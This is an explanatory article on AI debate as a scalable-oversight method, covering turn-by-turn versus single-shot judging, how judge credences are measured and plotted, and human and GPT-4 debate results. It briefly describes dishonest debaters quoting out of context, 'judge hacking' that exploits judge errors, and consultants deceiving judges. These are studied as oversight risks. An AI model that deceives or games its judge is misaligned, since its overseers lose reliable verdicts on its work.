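# Judging a Debate Once or Turn by Turn: How a Judge's Verdict Changes as the Debate Gets Longer

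## What does it mean to judge a debate once, or turn by turn?

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI that keep working once the systems are more capable than their supervisors.

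*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of work that calls for debate. An AI agent completes a research project in the quantitative social sciences and hands over a paper with its code. The project involved many small decisions, often with several plausible options each. The agent may have calculated statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then written about the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to find that out from the finished paper. An opposing system that has examined the same material can point to the step that went wrong, so the expert can check that step instead of the whole project.

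Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate should encourage truthful answers as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a refutation can only come after the lie, so it needs a later speech. If the debate ends or the judge decides too soon, the verdict may not take the refutation into account.

### A debate in two rounds

In an invented science fiction story, a pilot named Maren switches off a remote station's radio beacon. Two debaters who have read the story argue about why she did it, before a judge who has not read it. The honest debater argues, correctly, that Maren wanted to hide the station from raiders, while the dishonest debater argues that she wanted to strand the crew.

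The honest debater opens by quoting a crew member's warning that raiders steer by the signal. The dishonest debater opens by quoting Maren, who says, "Let them sit in the dark and wait." The line is in the story, but out of context it sounds like spite towards the crew. The judge now thinks it 35% likely that Maren was hiding the station. Then the honest debater quotes the sentence just before Maren's line, in which she is watching the raiders' ships on her screen, so "them" means the raiders. The dishonest debater answers that Maren had quarrelled with the crew that morning, which is true but irrelevant, and the judge raises its estimate to 85%.

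Each speech is a turn, and one speech from each debater makes a round, so this debate has two rounds and four turns. The honest debater's second speech is a rebuttal, which means it answers something the other side said earlier. The 35% and the 85% are credences, the probabilities that the judge gives to an answer. In single-shot judging, the judge reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict, so only the 85% is recorded. In turn-by-turn judging, the judge gives a verdict or a credence after each turn or round, so the 35% is recorded too. A prefix is the transcript up to the end of a given turn, so judging turn by turn amounts to judging a series of longer and longer prefixes.

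The second round is not always as helpful as the invented story suggests. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about whether a family in a short story is travelling together as missionaries or to make money. In the second round, each side accuses the other of misreading a character's words. A judge who cannot read the story has to work out which accusation is sound. A rebuttal can expose a misleading quotation, but a dishonest debater can also use one to discredit a fair quotation.

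### Three things that "multi-turn" can mean

In its simplest sense, "turn by turn" means that the debate has several speeches, but many papers call a round a "turn". The "two-turn" debates of Arnesen and colleagues contain four speeches. So do the debates in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which have an argument for each of two answers and a counter-argument to each argument.

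Debates also differ in how often the judge has to give a verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge makes a single decision after six speeches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also uses six speeches, but asks the judge for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. That design can show whether the debate as a whole changed the judge's answer or confidence, but not which speech caused the change.

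"Multi-turn" can also mean that the judge takes part. In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the judge writes questions and comments, and chooses after each round whether to continue. Khan and colleagues ran static debates, in which the judge only reads, and interactive debates, in which the judge may speak after each round.

| Experiment | Speeches | When the judge gives a verdict | What else the judge does |
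|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 4 | After each round | May abstain |
| Michael and colleagues | As many as the judge allows | Before the debate and after every round | Asks questions, comments, ends the debate |
| Khan and colleagues, static | 6 | At the end | Nothing |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | 6 | At the end | Asks questions or comments between rounds |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 4 | At the end | Nothing |
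| Carro and colleagues | 6 | Before and after the debate | Nothing |

These choices can interact. If a model judge starts afresh on every prefix, its verdict on the full transcript is the same as in single-shot judging, apart from random variation in the model's output. A person remembers their earlier answers, which may affect their later ones. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the debaters see the judge's credences as the debate goes on, so asking for a credence can also change what the debaters say next.

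### Who speaks when, and for which side

In a simultaneous round, both debaters write at once, and each sees only the speeches from earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second speaker reads the first speaker's contribution before writing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that the sequential order may be unfair because the second speaker can rebut the first speaker's final argument, but the first speaker cannot reply.

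Simultaneous rounds avoid this, but neither debater can answer the other in the opening round, so a simultaneous debate of one round contains two opening statements and no rebuttals. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments that used this format because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds as the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater can criticise the opponent in round two and defend itself in round three. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by sequential speeches. Their judges saw a round's speeches only after both were submitted, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which one it was.

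Most experiments fix the number of rounds in advance. When the judge decides when to stop, the effect of length is harder to measure, because judges will tend to prolong the debates they find difficult. Longer debates could then end in more mistakes even if the extra rounds didn't cause them. Only an experiment in which the researchers set the length can separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

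Formats also differ in how debaters get their positions. With assigned sides, the experimenters give one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and the judge picks between them. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, one debater argues for the answer it would choose on its own, and the opponent gets the other. In the proposer-critic debate of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer works out its own solution to a problem, and a critic reads it and either agrees or disagrees. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related format for mathematics, in which a solution is followed by a critique and, in one version, a rebuttal from the solver. The judge in a proposer-critic debate decides whether a single answer is right instead of choosing between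 two. The debate's length also determines who speaks last, which is the critic after two turns and the proposer after three.

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round held as much text as a round of debate. They intended this setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Elasky and colleagues think that assigning the consultant an answer makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline for debate, and let their consultant defend its own answer.

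Double consultancy, a variant from Arnesen and colleagues, is the more useful comparison for the question of length. The judge reads speeches for both answers, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote. The judge gets both sides at the same length as in a debate, but without the replies. If debate does better than double consultancy, the advantage must come from the debaters answering each other.

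### The hidden story

Several of the experiments use *QuALITY*, a reading test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. Other people then had 45 seconds per question to search the text and answer. On about half of the 6,737 questions, most of them answered incorrectly, although people with unlimited time agreed on the answer. These questions form the hard subset, which debate researchers generally use.

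These studies reduce the four answers to two, the correct one and a wrong one, usually the wrong answer that careful readers had marked as the most tempting. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only science fiction stories, which a judge is unlikely to know and cannot work out from general knowledge. Only the debaters read the story, so the judge depends on their arguments and the passages they choose to quote. This information gap stands in for the difference in knowledge between an expert system and its supervisor.

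Khan and colleagues use software to verify that quotations match the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and they tell the judge to trust only verified ones. The software doesn't check whether a quotation means what the debater says it means, so Maren's line about the dark would pass.

An information gap also lets each round give the judge new information. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per speech, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. At that rate, about 55 rounds would reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer need the debaters. The gap was narrower in the main experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where judges could look at the story themselves for up to five minutes per verdict.

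In other experiments, no text is hidden from the judge. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues includes mathematics, coding and logic questions in which the judge sees everything the debaters see, and Carro and colleagues had a strong model debate little-known scientific developments before weaker models and human non-experts. The judge and debaters in these experiments differ in capability. A further turn can still bring a better argument or a fact the judge did not know, but the debaters have no hidden text to quote. A result about debate length on QuALITY may therefore not carry over to a mathematics problem.

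### Being right and being sure

Accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge favours the correct answer, which usually means giving it a credence above 50%. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates and get 80 right. One says "80% sure" every time, and the other says "99% sure". They are equally accurate, but only the first is well calibrated. Anyone who relies on the second judge's stated confidence will trust its verdicts too much.

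Extra turns could affect a judge's confidence and accuracy differently. For example, judges might grow more confident with every speech without being right more often. We can't tell from a single debate whether this has happened. Maren's judge went from 35% to 85%, but to know whether 85% was the right level of confidence, we would need to check how often that judge is right across many debates judged at 85%.

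In proposer-critic debate, a judge can score well on accuracy without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. If the proposer is right on 70 problems out of 100, a judge who approves every answer scores 70%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct answers and on incorrect ones.

### What a turn costs

Each speech takes time to produce and to read. In a pilot by Parrish and colleagues, the better half of the judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and their verdict, and another 56 seconds once the counter-arguments arrived. Training a model can require many thousands of verdicts, so an extra minute per round can add many hours of judging. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls human time "typically one of the most expensive resources" in such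 a system.

Model judges are cheaper than human judges, but judging turn by turn makes them read more. In a six-speech debate, a judge that rereads from the beginning after each speech reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 speeches, while a judge that gives one verdict at the end reads six.

Michael and colleagues penalized judges for prolonging a debate. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final credence in the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Raising credence in the correct answer from 70% to 72.5% adds about 0.05 to the score, so another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to help by more than that.

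The verdict may also serve as a training reward. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the debater who wrote the solution, that debater receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends. Arnesen and colleagues reward a speech according to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. In both cases, a mistaken verdict trains the debaters to repeat whatever produced it. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. In another round, the honest debater may expose the trick, but the dishonest debater may also try a new one.

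## How is a judge's confidence recorded and plotted across a debate?

To plot a judge's confidence, researchers need its credence in the correct answer at each round. The four main ways to measure this are to ask the judge for a probability, read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, ask a model for its verdict many times and count how often it gives each answer, or have the judge rate its confidence before and after the debate. These methods can give different results for the same judge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so researchers should report which one they measured.

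### Asking the judge for a probability

Michael and colleagues scored their judges' stated probabilities with a logarithmic rule. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. If a judge is 70% sure of an answer, reporting 70% gives an average score of −0.88 and exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10, leaving aside the penalty for length. But the score depended only on the final probability, so judges had no such incentive to be careful with the earlier ones, which make up most of a plot. Judges also knew that the debaters could see their probabilities, so a judge could have understated their confidence to draw out more evidence.

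Model judges can state probabilities too, though some replies are unusable. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the judge had to end its reply with a pair of numbers such as [0.3, 0.7]. The experimenters recorded "No Answer" if they could not find the numbers after two tries or if the judge answered 0.5 and 0.5. A plot that leaves out the "No Answer" cases would exclude undecided judges along with badly formatted replies, making the judges look more decisive as a group than they were.

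Models also tend to overstate their confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with the share of repeated verdicts. Their models judged pairs of responses rather than debates. They grouped verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When Llama 70B judged which response was correct, the gap was 13 percentage points for stated confidence and 21 for repeated verdicts. When Qwen 32B predicted which response people preferred, the gap was 19 points for stated confidence and 8 for repeated verdicts. Neither method is reliably better, so researchers have to test the particular judge they plan to use.

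### Reading the answer tokens

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the judge has to answer in one word, these probabilities yield a credence directly. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a proposed solution was correct, and calculated

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

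If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20, and the rest is spread over other words, the credence is 0.75. A single run gives a finely graded number, so even small shifts between rounds are visible.

According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but most deployed models don't make them available. Even when they are available, they may need correcting. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They divided its raw scores for the two answers by 3.3 before turning them into probabilities, which lowers a credence of 99.9% to about 89%. They chose 3.3 because it gave the best calibration on questions about the latitude of cities. Judging a debate is a very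 different task, and the right correction might change as the transcript grows. The plotted confidence could then rise because the judge was becoming more overconfident, even if the evidence was no better.

Token probabilities are of little use when the judge reasons in writing before it answers, because the verdict token only copies a decision already made in the reasoning (*Cherry-pick Override*, 2026). *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the probabilities exceed 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured data format. If plotted, almost all of that judge's lines would lie near the top or bottom edge. For three Qwen3.5 models, token confidence tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

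### Counting repeated verdicts

In repeated sampling, researchers run the judge several times on the same transcript and use the share of verdicts for each answer as the judge's credence in it. This works with judges that reason and with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. For example, Kenton and colleagues used eight such votes as a training reward in 2026.

Eight votes allow only nine possible values, 12.5 percentage points apart. If a judge would choose the correct answer in 70% of a very large number of runs, the share from eight runs has a standard error of 16 points. A move from five votes to six between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the judge's view changed. Arcadia Alignment avoided repeated sampling in its main experiments because many solutions would tie, for instance with five votes out of five. When it let a judge reason, it sampled eight verdicts per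 transcript and reached much the same conclusions.

The share of votes may not show how confident the judge is. A judge that always picks the likelier answer will vote 8–0 whether it assigns that answer a probability of 60% or 99%. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0, which Carro and colleagues used for their commercial models, repeated runs give nearly identical replies, so the extra votes add almost no information. At higher temperatures the votes vary, but each verdict takes several runs. Radharapu and colleagues got their best results from ten samples, and taking ten samples at each of four points in a debate would mean forty runs.

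### Rating confidence before and after

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false and how confident they were from 0 to 100, once before a three-round debate and once after it. Collecting two ratings takes little time, but a judge whose confidence rose to 70% and then fell to 30% looks the same as one whose confidence fell steadily to 30%.

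A confidence rating isn't necessarily a probability. On the scale that Carro and colleagues used, 0 means "not at all confident" and 100 means "extremely confident". A judge who has no idea which of two answers is right should give each a probability of 50%, but might well rate their confidence at 0. If 0 is treated as 50% and 100 as certainty, a rating of 60 becomes 80%, but it could also be read directly as 60%. The two conversions would produce quite different plots from the same ratings.

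### A fresh judge or one that remembers

A continuing judge reads the debate one round at a time and answers after each round, with its earlier answers still in memory. A fresh judge sees a single prefix and has given no earlier answer. Researchers can get a fresh model judge by opening a new conversation for each prefix, but fresh human judging requires a different person each time. The plotted line for human judges then joins different people's answers, so it can't show anyone changing their mind.

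The choice affects how much a judge's view appears to change. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B a question with two possible answers, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model (left blank in some trials), and asked again. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. They had read the model's initial confidence from its token probabilities, which leaves no trace in the conversation. This method wouldn't work with a person, who will remember having answered.

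The fresh judge's credence may move more because of noise, not because the judge is more responsive to evidence. With its first answer hidden, the model sometimes switched even when the advice was blank, because of random sampling and small changes in the prompt's wording. A fresh judge's line across a debate contains the same kind of noise. Researchers can estimate it by giving several fresh copies of the judge the same prefix and measuring the spread of their credences. If a typical change between rounds is no larger than that spread, the speeches may not have caused it.

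A prefix also differs from a short debate. Debaters who expect three rounds may save a good quotation for the last one, while debaters with a single round would use it immediately. The first round of a three-round debate may therefore be less informative than a one-round debate.

### Swapping the labels and averaging

A model judge may favour an answer because it is labelled A or because its defender comes first in the transcript. To reduce this bias, Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate twice, once with the debaters in each order. Researchers can also swap the answer labels and average the two credences. If the judge gives the correct answer .80 under label A and .60 under label B, its average credence is .70.

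The difference between the two readings is also worth reporting. A judge that assigns the correct answer .90 under one label and .30 under the other averages .60, which counts as a correct verdict even though the verdict depended entirely on the label.

Swapping the order of speeches is easy when rounds are simultaneous, because neither speech in a round answers the other. In a sequential debate, the swap could put a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts. Researchers can still swap the labels, but they have to run a new debate to test the other speaking order. A person's first reading of a debate would influence their second, so Khan and colleagues randomised the positions for their human judges.

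In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, using both answer orders had little effect on accuracy, but it can still matter for a plot. If the correct answer has label A in half the debates, a preference for A raises the judge's credence in the correct answer in those debates and lowers it in the others. The effect may largely cancel out in the average but still distort each debate's line.

### Choosing the axes

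The horizontal axis shows the number of completed rounds, starting from 0, before anyone has spoken. The vertical axis shows the judge's credence in the correct answer, so a rising line always means the judge is moving towards the truth. Leaving out round 0 can be misleading. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's first credence was between 45% and 55%. But when Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, it chose the correct answer 85% of the time before reading any debate and 79% afterwards. Someone who saw only the 79% might think the judge was accurate because of the debate, when it was already accurate beforehand.

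On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, equally strong pieces of evidence don't produce equal steps. They do on a log-odds scale, which shows

ln(p / (1 − p))

for a credence p. A credence of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.10 and 90% becomes 2.20. Credences below 50% become negative. Suppose a debater produces a quotation that is three times as likely to exist if the answer is correct as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, it should raise a credence of 50% to 75%. A second, independent quotation of the same strength raises it to 90%, and a third to 96%. The steps shrink from 25 points to 15 and then to 6, but each one adds 1.10 to the log-odds.

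Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this property in a mathematical model of debates with independent evidence. The judge's final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the contribution of each argument, positive or negative. Real speeches are often not independent. For example, when the honest debater shows that a quotation was misleading, the judge should undo the change it caused, so the size of the correction depends on how much the quotation had moved them. The log-odds scale is still useful for seeing whether late rounds have less effect, because lines on a probability scale flatten near the top even when they don't.

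Credences of exactly 0 or 1 can't be plotted on a log-odds scale because their log-odds are infinite. Khan and colleagues let human judges enter only values between 5% and 95%, which keeps the log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94. For repeated verdicts, one solution is to add half a vote to each side, so an 8–0 result becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

### What the average hides

In the following four invented debates, the numbers are credences in the correct answer.

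| | Before the debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1 | .50 | .60 | .75 | .90 |
| Debate 2 | .50 | .40 | .55 | .70 |
| Debate 3 | .50 | .70 | .45 | .30 |
| Debate 4 | .50 | .55 | .60 | .60 |
| Mean | .50 | .5625 | .5875 | .625 |
| Correct verdicts | None yet | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The mean rises from .50 to .625, while accuracy is 3 of 4 after every round. Neither figure shows that two verdicts changed in round 2, when the judge gave up the wrong answer in Debate 2 (a rescue) and the correct answer in Debate 3 (a loss). Over the whole debate, the .20 gain in Debate 2 and the .20 drop in Debate 3 cancel out, so the rise in the mean comes entirely from Debates 1 and 4, where the judge favoured the correct answer from the first round and became more confident.

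Michael and colleagues summarise a debate by the base-2 logarithm of the final credence divided by the initial one, which measures the judge's information gain in bits. Debate 2 gains 0.49 bits and Debate 3 loses more, 0.74 bits. The average over the four debates is a gain of 0.21 bits. Like the mean, this figure does not show that any verdict changed.

A plot should therefore show the individual lines, perhaps in a pale colour, behind the mean. Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case in which the mean would be useless. The answer to a question depends on whether the number of hidden switches that are on is odd or even, and the judge expects every unseen switch to be off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge goes from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other. If the judges in half of a set of such debates always favour the opposite answer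 from the rest, the mean stays close to 50%, as it would for judges who never formed an opinion.

Opposite changes in different groups of judges can also cancel out in the average. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Accuracy across both groups was 52% before the debate and 51% after it. It rose from 91% to 93% among the judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false belief. On average, the debate moved both groups further towards the belief they had started with.

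### Separate panels for consultants

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so the line should go up when the consultant is honest and may go down when the consultant is dishonest. Averaging the two can produce a flat line even if the judge believes whatever they hear. In the session counts published by Rahman and colleagues, overall consultancy accuracy went from 61% to 60%, but it rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the correct verdict and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one.

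A dishonest consultant does not always lower the judge's plotted confidence in the correct answer. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, human judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of cases. Plotting honest and dishonest consultants in separate panels makes such differences visible.

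### Counting reversals in each direction

A reversal is a change in which answer the judge favours. Reversals in each direction need separate counts because final accuracy alone doesn't show how often judges switched each way. Among participants with mainstream views about COVID-19 in the study by Rahman and colleagues, the judge's answer changed in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies. Changes from right to wrong made up 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies, which leaves about 15.5% and 15.4% for changes from wrong to right. Judges therefore corrected mistakes about equally often in both formats, but fewer switched from right to wrong in debates, so final accuracy was higher in debates (71%) than in consultancies (56%).

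The 8.6% is a share of all debates, but only 64% of these judges were right at the start. Among the judges who started out right, the figure is about 13%.

The number of reversals also depends on how often the judge answers. If the judge's credence goes from .60 to .40 and back to .60, there are two reversals when the judge answers after every round, but none when the judge answers only before and after the debate. Because a reversal is any change that crosses .50, a drop from .51 to .49 is counted and a much larger drop from .95 to .55 is not. The counts are therefore easiest to interpret alongside the plotted lines.

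### When the judge ends the debate

Suppose the judge of the four invented debates may stop as soon as the credence reaches .70 or above, or .30 or below. Debate 3 then ends after round 1, at .70. After round 2, the mean of the other three is .633, compared with .5875 when all four continue. Their credences haven't changed, but the mean is higher because it no longer includes Debate 3, where the judge was about to move toward the wrong answer. Debate 1 ends after round 2, so only Debates 2 and 4 reach the last round.

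| Mean credence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four debates continue | .5625 | .5875 | .625 |
| Only debates still running | .5625 | .633 | .65 |
| Ended debates keep their last credence | .5625 | .65 | .6875 |

Accuracy changes even more. Among the debates still running, the judge favours the correct answer in 3 of 4 after round 1, 3 of 3 after round 2 and 2 of 2 after round 3. Extra rounds seem to raise accuracy from 75% to 100%, but it would have stayed at 75% if all four debates had continued. The plot includes the judge's switch to the correct answer in Debate 2, but not the switch to the wrong answer that would have occurred in Debate 3 if it had continued.

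Keeping the last credence of each ended debate, as in the bottom row, fairly represents the verdicts the judge delivered. All four are correct in this example because the judge stopped before making the mistake in Debate 3. But the row does not show what further rounds would have done, since it repeats the last credence as if it would never have changed. Stopping early can also produce a wrong verdict. If the credences in Debate 3 had been .50, .30, .55 and .70, the judge would have stopped on the wrong answer and missed the correction.

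The problem also affects real data. The human debates of Michael and colleagues lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and in a quarter of those that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after the first round. Later points on a plot of these debates would come from fewer and fewer debates, the ones judges had not yet felt ready to decide. The researchers' calibration plot has a related weakness. They pooled credences from all turns to have enough data at each confidence level, so a long debate contributes more points than a short one.

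Running every debate for a fixed number of rounds avoids the bias. With model judges, researchers can also let the debate run to its full length, recording confidence throughout and marking the round in which the judge would have stopped. If the judge did end the debates, the plot should at least give the number still running at each round. It can also show a separate line for each final length, so that each line follows the same debates from beginning to end.

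## How does a judge's confidence move during real debates?

Michael and colleagues ran the main experiment in which human judges gave a credence after every round. Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, sometimes as debaters and sometimes as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by average score. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

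There were 413 sessions in four conditions. The debaters and consultants were either people or GPT-4, and the judges were always people.

| Condition | Sessions | Average rounds | Information gained per round | Accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
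| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The scores include the penalty for continuing, and values closer to zero are better. The calibration error covers final verdicts only.

Judges of human debates reached more accurate verdicts in fewer rounds than judges of human consultancies, though the difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the study, in June 2023, so the two conditions had different mixes of judges. Adjusting for differences between judges hardly changed the result (p = 0.049). They estimate that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

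### How much a round moved the judge

At 0.09 bits per round, a judge gained about 0.24 bits over an average human debate of 2.7 rounds, the same as moving from 50% to 59% confidence in the correct answer. Judges gained this little despite being right 84% of the time because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who goes from 50% to 99% confidence in the correct answer gains 0.99 bits, while one who goes from 50% to 1% loses 5.64, so it takes almost six such correct verdicts to make up for one such error. This penalty also explains how judges of human consultancies could be right 74% of the time and still gain almost nothing per round.

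A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average judge beat that score only in human debate and did worse in the other three conditions.

Human consultants supplied more evidence than human debaters. They quoted 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and revealed 5.8% of the story over a whole session, compared with 3.5% in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, so later rounds often gave the judge little that was new.

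### Four judges and one question

The average gain per round doesn't show how a judge's confidence moves within a single debate. Michael and colleagues published some complete transcripts with the judge's credence after every round. They chose these to illustrate particular points, so they aren't a representative sample. Four of them are about the same question, which is why a Russian agent called Pashkov, in a comic story about rival spies, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

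| Condition | Credence in the correct answer, from before the first speech to the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | .50, .30, .60, .99 | Right |
| Human consultant defending the wrong answer | .50, .50, .50, .50, .50, .30, .50, .50, .54, .50, .50, .40 | Wrong |
| GPT-4 debate | .60, .50, .50, .50, .50, .50, .50, .65 | Right |
| GPT-4 consultant defending the correct answer | .50, .50, .50, .99 | Right |

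In the human debate, the judge's confidence in the honest debater's answer fell to .30 after the opening speeches, so the verdict would have been wrong if the debate had ended there. The judge thought the honest debater had not mentioned the weapons, but the debater had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The debater protested, and the judge later admitted the mistake. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge's confidence rose to .99.

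After four speeches in the human consultancy, the judge asked what evidence an opponent would use. The consultant replied that the Cubans end up under arrest with a store of weapons. The honest debater had opened the human debate with the same fact. But nobody in the consultancy argued that Pashkov was responsible for the arrest, and the judge's confidence moved to .30, away from the correct answer. Six speeches later, the judge settled on .40 and said the consultant might be hiding evidence.

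In the GPT-4 debate, the judge's confidence stayed at .50 for six rounds while the judge asked for more quotations. The debaters kept returning to the same two passages, and the judge gave up after the seventh round, calling the exchange "circular at this point". The GPT-4 consultant was defending the correct answer, so the judge's confidence of .99 in that consultancy can't be fairly compared with the .40 in the human consultancy.

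In another transcript, the judge's confidence moves much less steadily. A human consultant defends the wrong answer to a question about people who have their bodies altered to live on other planets. Over the first six speeches, the judge's credence in the correct answer goes from .55 to .40, .50, .30, .45, .25 and .35. The judge keeps asking for the text before and after each quotation, until the consultant has to quote a law that lets convicts shorten their sentences by undergoing the change. That law supports the correct answer, and the judge eventually chooses it, although the credence of .25 after the fifth speech had pointed to the opposite verdict.

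Long runs of .50 are hard to interpret. Since only the final credence counted towards the score, some judges may have entered .50 to mean "not convinced yet" without working out a probability.

The study's main results do not include the average credence after each round, which would show how typical these paths are. The data is available to download from New York University's archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*.

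### Too sure near the top

Michael and colleagues also compared judges' credences from all rounds with the correct answers. When judges were less than 90% sure of an answer, they tended to be right more often than they expected in human debates and less often than they expected in human consultancies. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four conditions.

Judges were also overconfident in their final verdicts. When they ended a human debate at least 95% sure, they were wrong 12% of the time, but they should have been wrong at most 5% of the time. Faulty questions may explain part of the gap. Still, when a judge's confidence climbs from 80% to 97% in the last round, the judge's accuracy may improve by less than that.

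GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error with all rounds included, but this is not very impressive because many of those credences were between 50% and 60%, where judges were better calibrated than at other levels. A judge who learns nothing from a debate can still be well calibrated by reporting a credence near 50%.

### Verdicts given too soon

The researchers read all of the roughly 24 human debates that ended in a mistake and labelled the causes. In 25% of them (about six), the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8% (about two), the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge the reasoning behind the change.

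One of the six was about a story in which a character named Robert has killed a man. The honest debater argued that Robert felt emotional and quoted a line about a tear on his cheek. The dishonest debater argued that cold logic had won Robert over completely. The judge's confidence in the correct answer fell from .50 to .30, and the judge stopped there, explaining that there was "likely to be no follow up", although the judge could have asked for one. Michael and colleagues describe this as a highly confident judgment, but the judge was only 70% sure of the wrong answer.

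The researchers had set the penalty for continuing low enough that a judge at 90% confidence would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. Judges still stopped early, perhaps because another round also took time and effort. The researchers suggest making judges wait for one more round after the opening speeches and after any change of sides, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

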